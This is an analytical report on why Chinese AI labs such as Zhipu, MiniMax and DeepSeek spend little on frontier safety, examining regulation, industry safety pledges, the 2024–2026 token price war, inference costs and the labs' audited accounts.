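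BotSmart claims that China's AI safety market was worth more than 89 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in 2024 and could reach 242 billion yuan by 2028. The ChinaTalk writer has good reason to doubt this. BotSmart gives a compound growth rate of 22.3 percent a year, but growing from 89 billion to 242 billion in four years would take about 28 percent. The Chinese word *anquan* also means both "safety" and "security", so the total may well include ordinary cybersecurity, and we can infer almost nothing from it about spending on frontier risks.

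The evidence only partly supports the view that Chinese labs already have a safety budget and are spending it on the wrong risks. A vendor fee of $11,000 is less than 0.01% of a startup's $300 million annual budget. The larger cost is staff time, and nobody has published a figure for it. Much of the work also does not transfer to other risks. People who maintain lists of banned words cannot run virology trials, although staff who test models for jailbreaks could probably learn to run standard cyber tests.

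If the CAC dropped its content rules, managers would probably put the money saved into the next model rather than into frontier risks. The compliance regime shows that they will fund safety work, even dull work with no value to customers, if they can't launch without it. Frontier tests don't hold up a launch, and ChinaTalk notes that regulators have responded little to Chinese companies' weak results on tests for biological and similar risks. In the budget model, the share spent on frontier safety, s, therefore depends on outside pressure at least as much as on a manager's values.

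### Whose job it is to set the standards

Chinese companies that promised a safety framework at the 2024 Seoul summit, including Zhipu, have not published one. Labenz guesses that they think the government should set the standards. The CAC reviews their services, keeps the register, and is in touch with them weekly or even daily. Companies seemed to accept this arrangement and to expect the rules to become stricter as models improve. A company that announced its own safety standards might look like it was overstepping.

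Labenz said he was not sure this was the full explanation, and he doubted that companies would complain about their regulators to someone like him. He also agreed not to name the people he spoke to, so nobody can check who told him what.

Some evidence supports him. Companies do help write standards, but inside official committees. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu are all listed as drafters of the national standard on generative AI. A company that can shape the rules in private has less to gain from publishing its own. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, also argued in its *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026) that industry urgently needs an overall framework for action on AI safety. If companies are waiting for the state to provide one, they have reason to think it may come.

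The main evidence against him is the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which seventeen companies signed that December, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and a ByteDance subsidiary. The alliance works closely with CAICT. Each company promised to name a leader responsible for safety, set up specialist teams, "define realistic safety risk baselines", have experts attack its models before release, and tell the public about risks and limitations. It also promised to do frontier safety research and share the findings.

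A company would be unlikely to overstep by doing what an alliance guided by the ministry had publicly asked of it. CAICT went further. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that CAICT asked the companies to describe their safety teams and evaluation data by March 15, 2025, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, with the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks as reference points. A Chinese company could have cited these requests as official justification for publishing its own framework.

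But the commitments are loose enough for a company to keep them without doing any frontier safety work in the sense used here. For large models, the testing clause gives priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law, but does not mention biological or cyber misuse. The research clause covers bias and discrimination as well as "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found much of the language close to that of the Seoul commitments, sometimes identical. The important difference is that the Seoul text centres on red lines, meaning risks a company will not accept and the steps it will take if a model reaches them. He suggests that a government trying to encourage AI may have seen red lines as too restrictive. China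 Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical, and treats the pledge as a perfect example of outsiders imagining a convergence with Western concerns.

In July 2025, CAICT and its partners expanded the original pledge with the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which added the prevention of frontier risks and international cooperation. CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and test verification. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader disputed this in a comment under the article, with a link to CAICT's site. The reader wrote that the new text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge. If the reader is right, DeepSeek's absence means little,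 and some companies have reported more to a state body than to the public.

Even if companies do leave frontier safety to the government, the government has not taken up the job. The CAC concentrates on content. China's counterpart to the American and British safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the association mainly represents China abroad and does not appear set up to test frontier models at home. As of October 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget. Singer and his co-authors also think the leadership's immediate priority is innovation that stimulates growth. The industry ministry's standards committee has planned rules touching on interpretability and the safety of agents, but in March 2025 it gave itself two to three years to finish them, so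 companies that wait for the state may be waiting until 2028.

### What the economic side can answer

Someone who blames scarcity can accept most of this and still argue that a shortage of money and chips is the underlying cause. Chinese models trail the best American ones partly because their developers have fewer chips. If Zhipu had OpenAI's computing power, it might already have caught up, and Li's reason for postponing work on dependence would no longer apply. Li noted that larger companies have more chips and can explore more widely, and that Zhipu was short of people.

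Compliance also uses up some of the slack. Li put Zhipu's core research team at about 100 to 200 people. If, hypothetically, five members of a 150-person team worked full-time on content tests, that would be 3.3 percent of the team, the same share of its budget that the startup in a lean year would need for an ambitious safety programme. A delay of several months can cost far more than a vendor's fee if rivals release new models in the meantime. Competition may even weaken the content rules. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, thought it unclear whether regulators could enforce the stricter requirements when competition was so fierce and models changed so fast.

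These replies have limits. Filing costs the large platforms too little to excuse low safety spending. Review delays also seem to have shrunk since 2023. Labenz found that regulators now handle many updates through regular contact with the companies, and that Chinese models were coming out quickly. Filing can also bring in money, because some cities require it for grants or cheaper computing power. These are occasionally worth millions of yuan, though companies may have to compete for them. And if compliance crowds out frontier safety work, then the rules determine which safety work a lab with little money does first, which supports much of the case that priorities explain the gap.

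The point about chips is stronger. A lab that is behind because it lacks chips will put each new chip into catching up, so scarcity and priorities lead to the same behaviour. But basic dangerous-capability tests need few chips and little money, and a manager who wanted the results could spare both. Scarcity better explains why a lab feels it must choose between safety and catching up than why it never runs such small tests.

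### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about how a lab would respond to particular events.

| Event | If money or chips are the cause | If catching up is the cause | If weak outside demand is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab raises a large sum but its models still trail | Safety work starts within a year or two | Little changes | Little changes |
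| A lab matches the best closed models on a small budget | Little changes | Safety work starts | Little changes |
| The CAC adds cyber or biological tests to the filing | Poor labs do the tests badly or ask for more time | Trailing labs do the minimum | Rich and poor labs run the tests within months |
| The state publishes a framework for frontier risks | Little changes without new money | Little changes at labs that trail | Companies publish policies that follow it |

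The first two rows will be hard to observe separately, because a lab that raises a large sum usually buys chips, and its models then improve. More safety work after a new funding round would therefore fit both the economic explanation and the catch-up argument.

A rule change would be a better test because it could apply to every company at once, whatever its finances. If cyber tests became part of the filing and Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba all ran them within a few months, lack of demand would look like the main obstacle. Companies might resist, as they did in an earlier case. The Cognitive Revolution reports that they told regulators they could not guarantee accurate answers, and the regulators softened a draft rule. If startups objected to the cost of cyber tests but the tech groups did not, that would support the economic explanation.

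Unpublished safety work would be the best evidence for Labenz's reading. If companies see the government as the proper audience, they should have told it more than they have told the public. CAICT asked the signatories for details of their safety teams, so its files may hold better evidence than any published count of papers or test results. Comparing the staff numbers in those files with each company's budget would show whether poor signatories devote a smaller share of their resources to safety than rich ones.

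## The price war from DeepSeek-V2 to 2026

Blaming low prices for small safety budgets requires evidence that those prices reduced the labs' income. Income is price times paid usage, so companies' published API prices and Chinese counts of the tokens that models process give a rough estimate. These figures are a poor guide to what a lab has left for research, and they contain no direct information about safety teams.

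### Why DeepSeek-V2 was cheap to run

When DeepSeek released V2 on May 6, 2024, it charged 1 yuan (about $0.14) per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and 2 yuan per million output tokens (the text the model writes). According to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, Baidu was charging 120 yuan per million output tokens for Wenxin 4.0 (Ernie 4.0). ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, which introduces an interview with DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng, credits two features of the lab's models with cutting the cost of inference enough to start a price war.

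One feature of V2 is its mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into many small networks, called experts. As *LIMINAL* (2025) describes, a learned router picks a few experts for each token, and the model runs only those and adds up their outputs. V2 has 236 billion parameters. For the smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite, *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists 15.71 billion parameters, of which 2.66 billion, or 17 percent, are active for any one token. The chips must still hold the whole model in memory, but they do far less arithmetic per token.

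The other feature, multi-head latent attention, saves memory during a conversation. As a model writes, it refers back to every earlier token. To avoid recomputing the numbers this requires, known as keys and values, it stores them for each token at every layer. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation. In the original form of attention, each layer has many parallel "heads", each storing its own keys and values. DeepSeek's version stores one compressed list of numbers per token at each layer, shared by all the heads, and computes the keys and values from it when needed.

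For V2 that list has 576 numbers, which at two bytes each over 60 layers comes to about 69 kilobytes per token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache for a conversation of 128,000 tokens at 8.8 gigabytes for V2, compared with 41.9 gigabytes for Meta's Llama-3-70B and 66.1 for Llama-3.1-405B. DeepSeek kept the design in its next model, for which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives a cache of 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B.

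A server with 400 gigabytes free after loading the model could hold 45 conversations of 128,000 tokens with V2 but only nine with Llama-3-70B. The server costs about the same per hour either way, so V2's cost per customer is much lower. Most conversations are shorter, but the ratio stays the same.

The saving also depends on the software. *Positions Are Not Facts* found that Transformers, a common software library, kept V2-Lite's expanded keys and values in the mode it examined. These take 138,240 numbers per token, while the compressed form would take about 15,600. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights gets the compressed design, but it needs good engineers to get the full benefit.

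KrASIA reported that a server run by High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, could bring in up to $35.40 an hour when fully used, with a gross margin above 70 percent. That implies a cost of at most about $10.60 an hour. If the server were half used and cost the same to run, the margin would be about 40 percent. V2's price was therefore profitable on busy servers, before counting research costs.

### The cuts of May 2024

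Within about two weeks, six other companies cut their prices or made models free. The table gives the headline prices in yuan per million tokens.

| May 2024 | Company and model | Earlier price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek, V2 | new model | 1 for input, 2 for output |
| 11 | Zhipu, GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 | ByteDance, Doubao Pro | new price list | 0.8 |
| 21 | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
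| 21 | Baidu, Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | paid | free |
| 22 | Tencent, Hunyuan-Lite | paid | free |
| 22 | iFlytek, Spark3.5 Max | not reported | 21 |

Baidu made its two models free four hours after Alibaba's announcement. Lim (2024), in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, reported ByteDance's claim that its price for business users was 99 percent below the industry average. Lim noted that Chinese companies often fight for customers this way, and that electric-car makers and cloud providers were also in price wars. In Zheng (2024), *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*, Zhang Junlin, a research head at the social media company Sina Weibo, attributed the AI price war to models having become so alike that a company had to match a rival's cut or fall behind.

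The steepest cuts mostly applied to lesser models. Liang said that Zhipu had cut the price of an entry-level product while its flagships stayed expensive, and that ByteDance was the first to truly match DeepSeek. After the cuts of May 22, Baidu's Ernie 4.0 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max still cost 120 yuan per million tokens, according to *騰訊參戰 大模型價格戰升溫* (2024) in Taiwan's Commercial Times. iFlytek advertised its top model as costing less than a fifth of that.

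A company that sold 100 million output tokens at Baidu's old price of 120 yuan per million took in 12,000 yuan, about $1,650. At DeepSeek's price of 2 yuan, it took in 200 yuan, about $28, and would have had to sell 60 times as many tokens to take in 12,000 yuan. For Alibaba's Qwen-Long, the income from 100 million tokens at the headline price fell from 2,000 yuan to 50.

Suppose serving a million output tokens costs a lab 0.6 yuan, which would leave a 70 percent margin at DeepSeek's price of 2 yuan. At a price of 120 yuan, the gross profit on about 600 billion tokens would pay for the illustrative $10 million safety team in the budget model. At 2 yuan, the lab would need to sell about 52 trillion tokens to pay for the same team.

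### Lower costs or subsidised prices

How much a low price harms a lab, if at all, depends on what it costs the lab to serve a token. If DeepSeek spends 0.6 yuan to serve a million output tokens and sells them for 2 yuan, it gains 1.4 yuan. If a rival with a less efficient model spends 6 yuan and matches the price, it loses 4 yuan per million tokens, and its total loss grows as it gains customers.

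In a July 2024 interview, translated by MR Online, Liang said that DeepSeek had calculated its costs, set V2's price slightly above them, and been very surprised by the reaction. He described its principle as "neither to sell at a loss nor to seek excessive profits". Asia Business Daily quotes him from the same interview as saying that the aim was not to win users and that costs had fallen first. A founder has reason to say this, but KrASIA's estimate of the server's margin supports him.

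The tech groups had other reasons for cutting prices. KrASIA described their models as a "storefront" for the cloud services they wanted to sell, and Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) reported that the groups were also facing more competition from state telecom companies. A group that gives a model away can recover the loss if the customer then rents storage and servers. Fu Sheng, who runs the app developer Cheetah Mobile, pointed out that startups have no such business to make up their losses. Wang and Wang (2024), two analysts at the Chinese think tank CCID, listed lower costs, data and users among the reasons for the price cuts, which they expected to squeeze startups.

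Some startups tried to stay out of the price war. Moonshot experimented with letting users tip. Lee Kai-Fu, who runs 01.AI, kept the price of its Yi-Large model at 20 yuan and said that price wars hurt everyone. His company has since moved from developing models to building AI agents for businesses, according to *China isn't trying to beat the U.S. at AI* (Ngai and Leung, 2026), an extract from a book on China's economy. Holding its price evidently did not make 01.AI a leading model developer, although competition on quality may have mattered as much as price.

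*Token价格分化，豆包加速商业化* (雷, 2026), a newspaper analysis, divides the price war into two rounds. In 2024 companies paid for low prices with their own capital or their parent group's money. In 2026 the main developers cut prices after making their models cheaper to run, though some still subsidised. The division fits the tech groups' behaviour but is too neat, because engineering had already made DeepSeek-V2 cheaper to run in 2024.

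China's Price Law, in force since 1998, forbids selling below cost in order to drive out competitors or monopolise a market. A regulator who applied the law to AI would have trouble proving a breach, because the cost of a token depends on how full the servers are, and a company could say that it offers a free model to advertise its cloud. If Liang's account is right, DeepSeek's price was above cost and so would not breach this rule, however much it hurt rivals.

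### How open weights hold prices down

Open weights keep prices low because cloud companies can host a published model without having paid to develop it. Tencent Cloud hosts DeepSeek's V4 models, for example, and cut its prices for them by as much as 97.5 percent in June 2026, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), a newsletter adaptation of reporting by the Chinese outlet LatePost.

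The developer can still sell things that the weights don't include, such as faster or more reliable service, but other companies may offer that too. The state think tank CAICT monitored four open models on different platforms between January and August 2026. According to IT之家's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍，每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026), some outside platforms clearly outperformed the developers' own services, and the speed of one model could differ almost twofold between platforms.

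Subscriptions are another possibility, because customers who pay monthly don't compare prices per token. MiniMax launched its M3 model with plans from $7.24 to $69.28 a month. ByteDance planned to keep Doubao's basic functions free and charge members for demanding work such as analysing long documents or making videos. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that some developers are also introducing commercial licences. A founder quoted by Ngai and Leung said that others use a free model to attract customers and then sell a better, closed one.

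A free model therefore caps the price at the cost of the cheapest competent host, and that cost can be high. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Zhou describes a test in which a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, running K3, processed about 4.05 million input tokens and generated as many output tokens in an hour. At a rental price of $8.99 per chip per hour, the server costs about $72 an hour, or about $17.80 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens together. Moonshot charges $15 for a million output tokens, plus a fee for input, so a small host renting chips at that price would have little room to undercut it. Moonshot's real costs surely differ, but the calculation suggests that open weights limit prices less for very large models than for small ones.

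Scarce chips weaken the cap too, because a host with full servers has no reason to compete on price. Under30CEO's *LLM API Pricing Climbs as Alibaba Lifts DeepSeek Rates* (2026) cites a price tracker that showed Alibaba raising its output price for DeepSeek's V4 Flash from $0.40 to $1.32 per million tokens. The tracker's report is weak evidence because it omits the platform and the date of the change. But DeepSeek had begun to charge the same $1.32 at peak times in August. If the tracker is right, a rival host raised its price to match the developer's instead of undercutting it.

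Government policy could also loosen the cap. Graylin told AI Proem that China's commerce ministry has been consulting companies about export controls on their most advanced models, including limits on foreign downloads of weights. With such limits, Chinese developers would compete against fewer foreign hosts.

### DeepSeek's cuts and rises in 2026

DeepSeek released V4-Pro in late April 2026. On April 27 it announced a temporary 75 percent discount and cut the price of cached input to a tenth of its previous level, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026) reported. Cached input is text the service has already processed, such as the long instructions that an AI agent resends with every request. The service charges much less for this text because it can reuse the keys and values it stored the first time.

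On May 22 DeepSeek made the discount permanent. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) put the new input price at $0.44 per million tokens, against $0.95 for Kimi and $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The phone and car maker Xiaomi followed on May 27 with cuts of up to 99 percent for its MiMo-V2.5 models. It attributed the cuts to engineering, including a cache that served 93 percent of repeated input. According to Jiang's *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (2026), ByteDance and Tencent also had to follow DeepSeek.

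By the end of June DeepSeek was already reversing course, telling customers that V4 prices would double at peak hours (9 am to noon and 2 to 6 pm in Beijing) to spread demand and keep the service stable. A larger change followed in mid-August.

| DeepSeek V4-Pro, yuan per million tokens | Cached input | Other input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| From May 22 | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
| From August 17, peak hours | 0.3 | 9 | 27 |
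| From August 17, other hours | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The "permanent" price lasted about twelve weeks. V4-Pro's original list price for output was 24 yuan, so the new peak price is 12.5 percent higher than the original and the off-peak price is a little over half of it.

The average input price for AI agents rose more than the main input price. If 93 percent of an agent's input is cached, which is Xiaomi's figure, its average input price was 0.23 yuan per million tokens at DeepSeek's May rates and is 0.91 yuan at the August peak rates, nearly four times as much.

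DeepSeek raised the peak price of its cheaper model, V4 Flash, from $0.28 to $1.32 per million output tokens. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at $1.20, was now cheaper. OpenAI had recently cut Luna's price by 80 percent. In September DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, whose cache needs a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor's. It lowered prices for output and cached input but kept separate peak and off-peak rates. An upgrade in October left prices unchanged, with input starting at $0.15 per million tokens, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

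Other Chinese developers' prices have also risen. Moonshot raised its API prices slightly with Kimi K2.6, a model for complex tasks. CAICT found that the average price of the Chinese models it monitored, adjusted for different ways of charging, rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Newly released foreign models averaged 117.8 yuan on the same basis, about 8.7 times as much, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026).

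The explanations for these rises are commercial. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". According to 聯合新聞網's *大陸AI大模型服務 揮別價格戰* (2026), CAICT's report attributes the rise to business customers' demand for the best models, which use several times as much computing power as light ones, at a time when chips are scarce. Part of the increase in the average price therefore comes from customers buying better models.

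Prices worldwide, however, fell that summer. The research firm SiliconData's index of spending per token dropped from $2.05 in late May to $0.97 on August 31, the lowest since the index began in late 2025. In 聯合新聞網's *中國大陸低成本服務引發削價競爭 AI詞元價格跌至歷史新低*, analysts attributed the fall to cheap Chinese open models and the American price cuts that followed. A world average can fall while Chinese developers raise their prices if enough customers switch from expensive American models to cheaper Chinese ones.

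### Whether the labs earned less

Between early 2024 and March 2026, daily token use in China grew from about 100 billion to more than 140 trillion, according to the head of the National Data Administration, quoted in 魏 (2026), *陸定調「Token」翻譯名「詞元」 截至3月日均詞元調用量已超140兆*. Even if every customer had switched from Baidu's price of 120 yuan to DeepSeek's 2, a 60-fold fall, this 1,400-fold increase in use would have raised total income about 23-fold. Most prices fell by less than 60-fold.

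The total includes tokens that nobody pays for. Doubao is free to most of its users. On August 1, 2026, the developer platform OpenCode processed 8 trillion tokens with DeepSeek's V4 Flash, and 5 trillion of them were free, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Hikes API Price Amid Rising Demand, Seeks US$7.4b Funding*. At $0.28 per million output tokens, the other 3 trillion would have cost customers at most $840,000, and probably far less, since input is cheaper than output. DeepSeek would have received that money only if the requests had gone to its own servers.

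Still, total income would have fallen only if the paid share of tokens had shrunk to less than one twenty-third of what it was in early 2024. This seems unlikely, though nobody has published the share. Much of the growth probably went to tech groups with popular apps, so a startup could have lost income while the market grew.

Prices and usage have both risen since. CAICT puts daily use at about 500 trillion tokens in June 2026, nearly four times the December level. If the average price also doubled, spending at list prices grew about eightfold. The labs' gross profit may have grown much less, because the models that customers now prefer cost more to run.

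Xiaomi's price cut in May shows how a company can gain customers and still lose income. *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China's AI Rivals to Slash Prices* (Jungco, 2026) reports that use of MiMo-V2.5 on OpenRouter rose more than tenfold, to 1.7 trillion tokens, in the week after the announcement. If every price had fallen by the full 99 percent, an elevenfold rise in use would have left Xiaomi with 11 percent of its earlier income on OpenRouter. It would have broken even if the average cut was about 91 percent.

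Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization* reports Liang as saying that even doubling current prices would have little effect on how many tokens customers use, and that further cuts would bring in little extra demand. Xiaomi's experience seems to contradict him, but a company that cuts prices alone can draw customers away from similar models even if total use stays about the same when every company cuts. Each company therefore has a reason to cut prices, and together they lose income.

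If Liang is right, most of the growth in usage came from better models and from AI agents, which use many more tokens than chatbots do, so the labs would have had much of that growth at higher prices too. In that sense, low prices cost them money even though their income probably rose. DeepSeek's August price increase is a partial test of this. If customers had kept using V4-Pro as before, DeepSeek's income from the model's output would have risen 2.25 times in quiet hours and 4.5 times in busy ones. In the week of October 5 to 11, DeepSeek still had the largest share of requests on OpenRouter, at 24.5 percent, though its September price cuts and new model would have helped.

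DeepSeek's low prices were also partly a choice. Zhou reports that Liang told investors in May that the API business should recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, and that he saw no need to charge as much as customers would pay. Equipment that lasts about five years would then earn back six times its cost, a gross margin of about 83 percent if equipment were the only cost. The Information reported an actual margin of 82.9 percent for the first seven months of 2026, before the August increase. So even at its lowest prices, DeepSeek charged well above the cost of serving its customers, although this margin leaves out research and salaries.

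Chinese customers would limit what the labs could charge even without a price war. Ngai and Leung write that Chinese companies often build their own software instead of buying it, so the domestic software market is about a quarter the size of America's. Jun Xu, an investor they quote, argues that AI is worth roughly what it saves in office salaries, which are much lower in China. A lab that sold mainly in China would therefore earn less than OpenAI for similar work.

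## What Zhipu and MiniMax earn and where the money goes

Zhipu and MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange on January 8 and 9, 2026, and had to publish audited accounts. These give a much better idea of what the labs earn than price lists and token counts do. Neither income statement has a line for safety, so as a proxy, this section compares the cost of a hypothetical safety team with each company's actual research spending. The comparison can show whether each company could have afforded such a team, but not whether it has one.

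### The accounts from 2022 to 2025

Zhipu, whose legal name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, reports in yuan (about 7.1 to the dollar), and MiniMax reports in dollars. The 2025 figures come from Zhipu's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the earlier ones from the companies' listing documents. Both compute figures and the margin on MiniMax's business platform come from an analysis in the newsletter China Innovation Watch, *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). Dashes mark missing figures.

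| Zhipu, million yuan | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57 | 125 | 312 | 724 |
| Gross margin, whole company | 54.6% | 64.6% | 56.3% | 41.0% |
| Gross margin, models installed at the customer's site | 53.6% | 68.2% | 66.0% | 48.8% |
| Gross margin, cloud and API | 76.1% | 31.0% | 3.4% | 18.9% |
| Research and development | 84 | 529 | 2,195 | 3,180 |
| Compute for research | – | – | – | 1,145 (first half) |
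| Staff at year end | – | – | – | 1,094 |
| Net loss | 144 | 788 | 2,958 | 4,718 |
| Adjusted net loss | 97 | 621 | 2,466 | 3,182 |
| Cash at year end | 219 | 1,249 | 2,269 | 2,259 |

| MiniMax, million dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 79.0 |
| Gross margin, whole company | – | -24.7% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| Gross margin, business platform | – | – | – | 69.4% (to September) |
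| Gross margin, consumer apps | – | – | – | about 5% (to September) |
| Research and development | 10.6 | 70.0 | 189.0 | 252.8 |
| Cloud computing | – | – | – | over 150 |
| Staff at year end | – | – | – | 415 |
| Net loss | 73.7 | 269.2 | 465.2 | 1,871.6 |
| Adjusted net loss | 12.2 | 89.1 | 244.2 | 250.9 |
| Cash at year end | 4.7 | 206.3 | 288.9 | 507.6 |

The net losses are much larger than the amount of cash the companies used. Before listing, MiniMax had sold investors preferred shares that they could return for cash under certain conditions. Accounting rules classify such shares as debt. When the company's valuation rises, so does the debt, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it has paid out no cash. These increases account for $1,590 million of MiniMax's $1,872 million loss in 2025. Zhipu recorded a similar item of 937 million yuan. The preferred shares became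 ordinary shares when the companies listed, so the effect should not recur. The adjusted loss excludes this item, staff pay in shares and the cost of listing.

China Innovation Watch's headline figure, a loss of more than $10 for each dollar of revenue, is too high partly for this reason. It also relies on Zhipu's accounts for the first half of 2025, when revenue was 191 million yuan. Revenue rose to 533 million yuan in the second half, probably because Zhipu books most of its sales only when a customer accepts a finished installation. On adjusted figures for the full year, Zhipu lost 4.4 yuan for every yuan of revenue and MiniMax lost $3.2 for every dollar.

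### Which products have thin margins

Zhipu earned 74 percent of its 2025 revenue by installing and customising models on customers' own servers. The buyers are mostly organisations that can't send their data to an outside cloud. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectus treasure-hunting!* reports that in the first half of 2025, telecoms companies supplied 13.6 percent of this income and other public-sector clients 29.4 percent. Customers provide the machines, so Zhipu doesn't pay for the chips that answer each request, and the price of a token hardly matters. Organisations still pay for this service even though Zhipu's flagship GLM-4.5 has open weights.

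This business's gross margin fell from 66 percent in 2024 to 48.8 percent in 2025. Zhipu attributes the fall to the extra staff and other resources it needed to meet customers' demands.

Zhipu's cloud business, which sells access to its models over the internet, is a much better example of thin margins. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 3.4 percent in 2024 and minus 0.4 percent in the first half of 2025. The margin for all of 2025 was 18.9 percent, which implies about 22 percent in the second half. Zhipu credits more efficient inference, larger scale and higher prices. Before the full-year results came out, China Innovation Watch blamed the price war for the thin margins and called the business "economically unviable at scale", a judgment those results do not support.

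Zhipu's overall margin fell by about 15 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Costlier installations lowered it by about 13 points, and the low-margin cloud business's growing share of revenue lowered it by another 7. A better cloud margin raised it by 4. Low token prices therefore explain only some of the fall.

MiniMax has the opposite pattern. Its business platform, which sells API access and licences to companies and developers, had a gross margin of 69.4 percent in the first nine months of 2025. The company made a gross profit of $12.5 million on revenue of $53.4 million, and the platform would have supplied about $10.7 million of that profit. The consumer apps would have supplied the other $1.8 million on revenue of $38 million, a margin of about 5 percent.

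Consumer apps earn so little because few users pay. In those nine months, MiniMax averaged 27.6 million monthly active users, but only 1.8 million people paid for anything at any point. The largest product, a companion app called Talkie abroad and Xingye in China, took in about $5 per paying user from subscriptions and top-ups. MiniMax also has to pay for the chips that serve nonpaying users, and only advertising offsets that cost.

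The 69.4 percent figure needs some caution because a company that runs several products on the same rented chips has some choice in how it divides the bill between them. MiniMax also sells video and speech models, where competition on price may be weaker, and it earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China. Its platform gained customers while the average paying customer spent less, $6,167 in the nine months against $12,454 in all of 2024. MiniMax attributes this to smaller customers joining, but falling prices would have had the same effect.

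Margins are thin on Zhipu's API and MiniMax's apps, but not on Zhipu's installations or MiniMax's platform. Both companies make a gross profit overall.

### Research costs more than customers pay

Zhipu's and MiniMax's losses come from research. In 2025 Zhipu spent 3,180 million yuan on research and development, 4.4 times its revenue, and MiniMax spent $252.8 million, 3.2 times its revenue. Even if serving customers had cost Zhipu nothing, its revenue would have fallen almost 2.5 billion yuan short of its research spending. In 2024 Zhipu spent 2.2 billion yuan on research, while an industry estimate put the Chinese market for large language models at about 5.3 billion. Zhipu had about a fifteenth of that market, so no plausible price increase would have let it cover its costs from customer revenue.

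Most of the research money goes on compute. China Innovation Watch puts Zhipu's research spending on computing services at 1,145 million yuan in the first half of 2025, or 72 percent of the total. The 2.2 billion yuan that Zhipu spent in 2024, sometimes quoted beside this share, covers a different period. For 2025 as a whole, Zhipu's entire staff cost 1,363 million yuan, including shares. Even if all of them had worked in research, at least 57 percent of the research budget would have gone on other things, and compute is the only other large item the company mentions. The same calculation for MiniMax gives at least 67 percent.

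Both companies mainly rent their compute. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, which it calls a "light-asset" strategy, and by 2025 Zhipu's five largest suppliers were all cloud providers. Zhipu's capital expenditure fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025 as it moved from leasing equipment to buying computing as a service. Both companies count the cost of rented chips as research spending, so their research budgets are a fairly complete measure of what they spend on developing models.

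Investors cover the difference between what the two companies earn and what they spend. Zhipu raised more than 8.3 billion yuan in eight rounds before listing, about seven times its total revenue from 2022 to 2025. MiniMax received about $1.5 billion from financing between 2022 and September 2025 and earned $87 million in revenue over the same period. Yicai's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* gives Alibaba's stake as 13.7 percent and Tencent's as 2.6 percent. A group of Alibaba companies was also among MiniMax's five largest suppliers in 2025, so some of the money may return to Alibaba as payment for computing.

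MiniMax gained $27.3 million in 2025 from financial investments made with its unspent cash, more than its gross profit of $20.1 million.

The companies still relied on investors after listing. The Bamboo Works' *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return* reported that Zhipu planned to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai as well. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026) described another sale in July at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 a share, compared with the HK$116.20 investors paid in January. The planned US$4 billion would be roughly 39 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue.

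Customers still matter indirectly because a price war could deter investors, but investors have so far kept buying through two years of low prices. Zhipu's research spending rose by 45 percent in 2025 while its gross margin fell.

### What a safety team would cost

Hiring 20 frontier safety researchers at 2 million yuan each would cost Zhipu 40 million yuan, or about $5.6 million. The assumed pay is generous, since Zhipu's average employee cost about 1.25 million yuan in 2025 including shares, and about 0.74 million without them. MiniMax's average was about $203,000, or 1.4 million yuan.

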